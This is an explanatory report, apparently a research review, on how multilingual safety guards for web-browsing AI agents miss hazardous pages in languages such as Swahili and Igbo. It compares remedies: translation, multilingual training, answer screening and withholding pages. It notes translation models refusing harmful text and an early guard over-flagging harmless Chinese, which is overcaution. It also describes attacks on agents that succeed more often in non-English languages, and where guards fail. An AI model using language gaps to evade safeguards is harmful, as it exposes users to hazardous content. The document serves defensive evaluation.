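| Larger open | English | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Larger open | Chinese and Hindi | 64.2% | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Larger open | Lower-resource | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| Closed | English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Closed | Chinese and Hindi | 67.2% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Closed | Lower-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

The small open models had a lower harm rate in lower-resource languages than in English, but they refused no more often. Their failure rate rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, which is enough to account for the whole drop in harm.

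The comprehension probe supports the same conclusion. With copyright requests excluded, the small models' harm rate was 71.0% on lower-resource requests they had understood and 67.9% on the same requests in English. On requests they had not understood, the rate was 53.7%, down from 63.8% in English. The rate could remain above 50% because the page was in English in this comparison, and a model can repeat a hazardous English page without understanding the Igbo request that led to it.

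Failures were even more common when the small models had to write in the language of a translated page. In Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% of their harmless answers were refusals and 51.5% were failures or deflections. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were failures or deflections. Some generic answers may be deliberate attempts to withhold help. Excluding them would lower the share of failures and deflections to 34.5% in Chinese and Hindi and 62.5% in Igbo and Swahili. For the larger open and closed models, between 70% and 91% of harmless answers were refusals in each language.

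A low harm rate may not last beyond the next model if it comes from the model failing at harmful requests rather than refusing them, so an operator should count refusals and failures separately before trusting the rate. Running harmless requests in the same language also helps, since a model that fails on those too is probably not refusing the harmful ones.

### How far to trust the numbers

One weakness is that language models translated all the requests and pages, and the researchers couldn't find suitable native speakers to check the requests. An automatic audit with a strict standard accepted 91.2% of the Swahili requests but only 74.0% of the Igbo ones. Because the pages were translated from English, the results may not carry over to pages that people wrote in Igbo or Swahili.

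The harm rates also depend on automatic judges. Native speakers scored 400 answers each in English, Chinese and Hindi, and their scores exactly matched GPT-4o's for 85%, 81% and 78% of them, respectively. No native speakers checked the scores for the four lower-resource languages. In those languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmful-or-not labels matched GPT-4o's for 73% to 86% of answers, and Gemini labelled fewer answers harmful in every language. In a sample of answers to Igbo requests, translating the answers into English before scoring raised the share judged harmful from 46.6% to 57.1%. The absolute harm rates for these languages are therefore rough. The tool-call rates are more reliable because they come from counting calls.

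Some small models often called the tool but then gave no answer that could be scored. Llama 3.1 8B called it for about 208 of the English requests, but only 60 of its answers were counted in the harm rate. Newer models have replaced all four closed models, so the direction of these effects is more likely to last than their size.

### Other studies of agents in several languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar language effect for a different danger. The team translated 400 tasks from the Agent Security Benchmark, which tests whether an attacker can make an agent misuse its tools, into 11 languages. Against an agent running on GPT-5-mini, 32.7% of the attacks succeeded in English and an average of 47.3% succeeded in the other languages.

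Chinese had the highest rate, at 58.7%, while Italian and Spanish had the lowest, at 39.2%. With Qwen2 7B, Chinese was slightly safer than English (44.7% versus 48.2%), so the ranking of languages depends heavily on the model. None of the 11 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

Hofman and colleagues translated only the input and left the agent's tools and documents in English. *MAPS* is therefore comparable to the request-language part of the October study, and operators can learn nothing from it about foreign-language pages. Translating the input back into English before the agent saw it cut the average attack rate from 47.3% to 40.4%, about halfway to the English rate. In both studies, translating back into English removed only part of the effect.

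By contrast, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found that language had no strong effect on how far agents would help with illicit tasks over several turns of conversation. One possible explanation was that agents were more willing to help in lower-resource languages but less able to complete the tasks. To test this, the researchers gave harmless tasks to Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models did about equally well in all the languages, so lower ability didn't explain the result.

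The newer models may be more consistent across languages than those in the October study, or the difference may come from the use of multi-turn conversations. Over several turns, a user can wear down a refusal in English too, so language makes less difference. In the October study, the model decided whether to fetch a page after a single request, and that decision varied greatly with language. Running the October study's tool-call test on the newer models would help show which explanation is right.

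## Estimating what passes and choosing a remedy

An operator can estimate how many harmful answers draw on hazardous pages in one language:

harmful answers = N × m × u × h

N is the number of hazardous pages in that language that the agent reaches over some period, and m is the share of them that the guard misses. The reader model understands a share u of the missed pages, and it turns a share h of the pages it understands into harmful answers.

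A guard probably catches the most blatant pages. If the pages it misses are less useful, a harm rate measured on all hazardous pages will be too high for the pages that get through.

### A worked estimate

The example compares Chinese, which guards cover fairly well, with Swahili, which they cover poorly. The weak reader's rates are the averages for the four small open models in the October study by Nawal and colleagues, and the strong reader's rates are the averages for the study's four closed models.

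| Input | Chinese | Swahili | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N, hazardous pages reached | 1,000 | 25 | Assumed, roughly in proportion to the text in mC4 |
| m, miss rate | 50% | 75% | Assumed, from the results explained below |
| u, weak reader | 93.6% | 44.0% | Measured on requests, assumed for pages |
| u, strong reader | 98.9% | 90.8% | Measured on requests, assumed for pages |
| h, weak reader | 64.3% | 64.3% | Measured on English pages, assumed for these languages |
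| h, strong reader | 46.5% | 46.5% | Measured on English pages, assumed for these languages |

The example's miss rates are based on Llama Guard 3, which flagged 53.7% of enabling English pages in the better of its two tests. *CultureGuard* (2025), a paper on training multilingual guards, reports that this guard's recall on MultiJail prompts was 68.7% in English and 61.0% to 66.0% in three other languages. The same relative loss on pages would reduce its recall to about 50%. The example halves that recall for Swahili, because Shin and Hwang's figures suggest that Qwen3Guard misses at least half of unsafe Swahili responses. Another guard could lose far more outside English. On MultiJail, Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2's recall fell from 91.8% in English to between 43.5% and 54.9% in the other languages.

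These inputs give the following numbers of harmful answers:

| Reader | Chinese, per 100 pages reached | Chinese, total | Swahili, per 100 pages reached | Swahili, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 30 | 301 | 21 | 5 |
| Strong | 23 | 230 | 32 | 8 |

With the strong reader, a Swahili page is more likely than a Chinese one to end in a harmful answer, but nearly all the harmful answers come from Chinese pages. Upgrading from the weak reader to the strong one reduces harmful answers from Chinese pages by about a quarter, because the strong reader refuses more often. It also increases harmful answers from Swahili pages by half, because the strong reader understands twice as many of those pages.

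The October study also measured harm rates with translated pages, which partly checks u × h. The strong reader's product is 46% for Chinese and 42% for Swahili, and the measured rates were 43.2% and 42.9%. For the weak reader, the product matches the measured rate in Chinese (60% against 60.3%) but not in Swahili (28% against 69.1%). The small models may have understood the pages better than the probe indicated, or they may have answered the English requests from their own knowledge, which the formula leaves out because those answers don't draw on the page.

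### Which input moves the result most

In a product, doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs that matter most are the least certain ones. Here are plausible ranges for Swahili with the strong reader, changing one input at a time from the base result of 7.9:

| Input | Range | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages reached | 2.5 to 250 (assumed) | 0.8 to 79 |
| Miss rate | 50% to 95% (assumed) | 5.3 to 10.0 |
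| Share understood | 75% to 99% (assumed) | 6.5 to 8.6 |
| Harmful use | 21.4% to 73.5% (lowest and highest closed model on English pages) | 3.6 to 12.5 |

The estimate depends mostly on the number of pages reached, which nobody has published for any language. The choice of reader model is the next largest factor. The range given for it is probably too narrow, because it is based only on openly harmful requests. Comprehension matters much more with a weak reader, because a weak reader's comprehension varies so widely between languages.

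The miss rate is already so high that a guard that missed everything would raise the result by only a third. But a guard that missed 10% would cut the result by 87%, so improving the guard is still worthwhile.

### Two guards that fail on the same pages

If two guards each miss 50% of hazardous Swahili pages, multiplying the rates suggests that 25% get past both. This is correct only if the guards' errors are independent.

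Suppose half the hazardous pages contain chemical names in Latin script and the rest are plain Swahili prose. Each guard misses 10% of the pages with chemical names and 90% of the prose pages, so each misses 50% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, 1% of the pages with names and 81% of the prose pages get past both guards. That is 41% of all hazardous pages, compared with the 25% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

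In general, if the guards' miss rates are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the example, ρ is 0.64. If either guard can block a page, the share of hazardous pages that both miss can't exceed the smaller miss rate, so adding a second guard never lets more through. But it may add little besides false alarms.

Many guards may fail on the same inputs because they have related base models or shared data. Qwen3Guard and *HaloGuard 1.0* both start from Qwen models, and HaloGuard and *CREST* both drew on the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. Running one guard twice may add almost no protection. In an English study by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 passed 17 of 577 harmful requests when it saw the request alone. It passed nearly all of those 17 again when it saw each one with a page on the subject.

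An operator should run both guards on the same labelled pages and count the pages that both miss. With 300 hazardous pages and a joint miss rate near 40%, the 95% interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either way. A guard that checks the Swahili page and one that checks the English answer will probably fail together less often than two guards that both check the page, because they classify text in different languages.

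### Translating the page before screening

If a guard works best in English, the system can translate each page into English and screen the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system in *X-Guard*. A detector identifies the language, a translation model turns other languages into English, and a three-billion-parameter guard writes a short assessment followed by a label. They trained the translator on harmful text because they suspected ordinary translation models had seen little of it.

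They tested the system on 500 model responses, which Google's translation service had put into about 130 languages:

| | English | Other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 96% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 23% |

Speakers of the other languages would see more hazardous text get through and more harmless text blocked, nearly a quarter of it. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translator was built on a model that covered about 50 languages, and its translations into English stayed much worse for the languages they added.

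Good coverage didn't guarantee a benefit either. The system classified 85.0% of Hindi texts correctly, against 72.8% for Llama Guard 3 working directly on the Hindi, but only 70.4% of French texts, against 87.2%. These results show why each language should be tested separately, though a current translator would probably do better.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared translating text into English with classifying it directly, using toxicity-labelled text that people had written themselves. In 13 of 16 languages, the best translation pipeline beat the best classifier trained on other kinds of data. It won in only three of seven against classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test. The languages that most need translation benefited least from it, because the benefit grew with translation quality and the amount of text in a language.

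Language models used for translation can refuse to translate harmful text. Meta's team reduced refusals by training a model specifically for translation, but this sometimes made toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages. An operator screening pages could hold a page for review when the model refuses to translate it. If the system instead passes the refusal message to the guard, the guard will label that message safe.

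Even perfect translation can't raise recall above what the guard achieves on English pages. If translation loses a tenth of the hazards that Llama Guard 3 would have caught, its recall on Swahili pages would be 0.9 × 53.7%, or 48%. That is nearly double the assumed 25%, but the guard would still miss more than half of the hazards.

Software can detect some bad translations. HaloGuard's developers dropped a translation if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct, or if any pair of adjacent words appeared at least four times. These limits suit short prompts, but an operator would have to loosen them for pages, where word pairs naturally recur. To find refusals in any language, they compared each output with 16 standard refusal phrases, using a model that maps similar meanings to similar vectors. Refusals had similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of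 0.72 separated them well. These checks catch refusals and gibberish but not a fluent translation that leaves out the hazardous paragraph.

The main argument for translation is that an operator can add it to an existing English guard without training anything. Translation also gives reviewers a text they can read. However, it adds delay and expense to every page, including the vast majority that are harmless.

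### Training a guard in more languages

A guard trained in more languages needs no translator while the agent is running, but its developers still have to find training examples. *CREST* relies on transfer between related languages. It translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged a multilingual model's internal representations of the prompts in each language, and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. It then trained the guard on translated data from one or two well-resourced languages in each cluster, 13 in all.

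The guard did almost as well in 11 low-resource languages outside its training data as it did in English. The larger version's average F1 was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the other languages. In another experiment, training on Hindi worked about as well for Sindhi as training on Sindhi itself (86.1 against 85.6). If that holds more widely, developers don't need labelled examples in every language.

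However, both the training data and these tests were largely machine-translated. The larger version scored only 56.8 on *Cultural Kaleidoscope*, a benchmark of naturally collected text. Consistency across languages also doesn't mean high recall. The model's F1 on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, converts to a recall of about 77% in English and 80% in Hausa, so it misses a fifth or more even of short, openly harmful requests.

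HaloGuard's developers trained it directly on 46 languages. At first they translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. They fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with its harmless partner, so that language no longer predicted the label.

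The developers' translation checker, which wrongly rejected 29 of 30 Amharic texts, could have caused the opposite failure, because they ran it only on harmful examples. If they had left it on for Amharic, it would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples and left the harmless ones, and the guard might have learned to treat Amharic text as safe. Translators' refusals skew the data the same way. They removed 5% to 20% of harmful examples in a typical language and more in low-resource ones. A developer can catch both problems by counting harmful and harmless examples in each language after every filter.

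Adding languages to a guard's training data can also weaken it in English. When HaloGuard's developers merged the translations without limits, harmless translated examples made up about two thirds of the data, and recall on English benchmarks fell. They then capped the number of examples per language and protected the English ones. Even so, the smaller released model flags more than 60% of harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian language groups, so balanced training data doesn't guarantee a usable false-positive rate.

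In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) avoided translation as far as they could. They had language models write prompts and responses for particular Southeast Asian countries, topics and types of speaker. In separate runs, models labelled each text ten times, and the average determined the final label. This produced 870,000 examples in each of eight languages, including English.

Native speakers who checked a sample of the data judged 79.5% of it good and another 12.3% awkwardly written but correctly labelled. Most of the rest was again in the language with the least support, Burmese, where the models sometimes mixed in Thai and English and the labels were wrong.

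The largest SEA-Guard model slightly outperformed Qwen3Guard 8B on general harmful prompts in Southeast Asian languages and did about as well on responses. Adding general safety data would have improved its general scores but made it worse on culturally specific harms. An operator worried about technical hazards might accept that trade, since chemistry varies much less between countries than customs do.

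Tasawong and colleagues left out Lao and Khmer because no benchmarks existed for testing a guard in them. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash understood 99% of the harmful Lao requests in the comprehension probe, so a reader model can handle a language before anyone can test a guard in it.

More training could help speakers of these languages more than any other remedy, because it can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms without withholding anything from them. But it is slow, and few operators can do it themselves. None of these three projects tested its guard on hazardous web pages.

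### Classifying from a multilingual model's internal features

Some guards classify a model's internal activity instead of generating a label. The developer runs labelled English texts through a multilingual model, records the activity in a middle layer, and trains a small classifier on it to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. Features shared between languages could let the classifier work on Swahili pages without Swahili labels.

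If the operator uses the reader model itself in this design, the classifier would fail mainly on pages that the reader doesn't understand, and those pages can do little harm through the agent.

But there are good reasons for doubt. Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English refusal signal in Hausa, Twi and Amharic. A classifier that relied on that signal would miss harmful text in those languages, though one trained on other features might not. Length is another problem, since kNNGuard performed poorly on longer texts.

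The operator also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give for closed models. An operator with an open model could run a small test of the idea by training the classifier on English pages and measuring how well it separates translated hazardous pages from translated harmless ones in each language. If the scores for the two groups overlap heavily in Swahili, the features have not transferred to that language.

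### Screening the answer

A guard on the answer works in the user's language, whatever the language of the page. In their English retrieval study, Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the answers of eight open models, together with the harmful requests, and counted a flagged answer as a refusal:

| How the model got the page | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | False-positive rate |
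| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| In the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetched with a tool | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Fetched in an earlier turn | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

With a fetched page, the guard filtered out 89% of harmful answers, but it flagged at most 53.7% of enabling pages. Answers are shorter than pages and have less harmless text around the hazard, which probably explains part of the difference.

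The openly harmful requests probably explain much of the rest. The same guard's flag rate on enabling pages fell from 88.9% to 42.2% when a neutral request replaced the harmful one. Nobody has measured whether recall on answers falls in the same proportion, but if it does, the filter would catch about 42% of harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

The test probably inflated the false alarms too, because every harmless answer in it responded to a harmful request, and some will have discussed the subject while declining to help. Ordinary questions should trigger far fewer false alarms. But blocking 21–25% of acceptable answers to sensitive questions would hurt researchers, journalists and people seeking safety advice.

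Answer screening suits an English-speaking user whose agent opens a Swahili page, because the answer will nearly always be in English. It helps a Swahili speaker much less, because the answer will be in Swahili. The system could have the reader draft the answer in English, screen the draft and then translate it, but this is untested, and any translation errors would affect Swahili speakers.

An agent that can send messages or run code could also use material from a hazardous page before it answers, and a guard on the final answer would not check that step.

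### Withholding pages in languages without measured recall

An operator can block all pages in languages where nobody has measured the guard's recall. A language identifier labels the extracted text, and the system passes only pages in approved languages to the reader model. Text in other languages then gets through only when the identifier makes a mistake or a page mixes languages.

Withholding every page in a language means a false-positive rate of 100% for its speakers. If we assume that one in 10,000 Swahili pages is hazardous, an agent would fetch 250,000 pages to reach 25 hazardous ones. With the strong reader, withholding all 250,000 would prevent about 8 harmful answers, or one for every 32,000 pages. Most of those pages would be things like news, local services and farming advice, often with no good English equivalent.

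These users are already at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues found that chatbots cite fewer sources in Twi than in English, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points to evidence that people who ask in their own language can get less protection from harmful output. Withholding pages would reduce one kind of harm but deepen this inequality. It would also penalise speakers of languages such as Lao for the lack of a benchmark, which they can do little about.

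The operator could limit the rule to requests or search queries about hazardous subjects. This keeps most pages available, but it fails when the request looks innocent. Alternatively, the agent could show the link without reading the page. People who know Swahili could still read it, and others would have to find another way to translate it. This seems a fairer compromise than hiding the page, since much of the added risk comes from giving people text they could not otherwise read.

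Companies' public statements help little in deciding which languages to approve. Microsoft's list of eight tested languages, for example, includes no recall figure for retrieved pages in any of them.

### Comparing the remedies

The worked estimate gives a rough comparison for the strong reader. Every row keeps the assumed 1,000 hazardous Chinese pages and 25 hazardous Swahili ones:

| Remedy and assumption | Harmful answers, Chinese | Harmful answers, Swahili |
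| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 230 | 7.9 |
| Translation that loses 5% (Chinese) or 10% (Swahili) of English recall | 225 | 5.5 |
| Guard with Llama Guard 3's English page recall in both languages | 213 | 4.9 |
| Guard with 80% page recall in both languages | 92 | 2.1 |
| Answer screening with 89% recall | 25 | 0.9 |
| Answer screening with 42% recall | 133 | 4.6 |
| Withholding all Swahili pages | 230 | 0 |

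Withholding Swahili pages removes every harmful answer from that language but only 3% of the total. Raising guard performance in other languages to the English level also achieves little, because English performance on whole pages is so low. A guard that handles long pages well in the languages with most of the technical text would do much more. The 80% in the table is plausible, since several guards exceeded it on long artificial English texts.

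These numbers support screening answers first if most users write in English, then choosing a page guard for its recall on long text. Translation is worth adding in languages where tests show a clear gain. For the remaining languages, showing links without reading the pages seems better than a complete block, at least when the request concerns a hazardous subject.

An agent in a product for Swahili speakers might reach 1,000 hazardous Swahili pages instead of 25, which would mean about 317 harmful answers if the operator added no safeguards. The answers would also be in Swahili, so answer screening would lose much of its advantage. The operator needs a guard tested in Swahili, and withholding Swahili pages would defeat the purpose of the product.

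### Checking that a remedy still works after deployment

Random checks of live traffic can't show that a guard catches hazardous pages. If one page in 10,000 is hazardous and the guard misses 75% of those, a reviewer who reads 300 unflagged pages can expect to find about 0.02 hazardous ones. Finding none therefore gives the reviewer almost no information about the guard's recall.

The operator instead needs a fixed, private set of labelled hazardous and harmless pages in each important language, including some that people wrote in that language rather than translated into it. Running these pages through the whole system after any change to the guard, translator or text extraction would show whether recall has dropped. The set shouldn't include translations of pages used for training, because the guard may recognise them. HaloGuard's developers avoided this problem by keeping each prompt,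 its harmless partner and all their translations together in either the training data or the test data.

False alarms are much easier to monitor. Hazardous pages are so rare that the share of live pages the guard flags nearly equals its false-positive rate. If it flags 2% of English pages and 20% of Amharic ones, it is almost certainly blocking harmless Amharic text, as the early HaloGuard did with Chinese. A very low flag rate could mean either good precision or a guard that can't read the language.

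The number of pages the agent reaches also needs regular checks, because it had the widest range in the estimate. The operator can compare the logged languages of fetched pages before and after changing the search provider or reader model. A new reader model needs new comprehension and harm tests, even if the guard stays the same.
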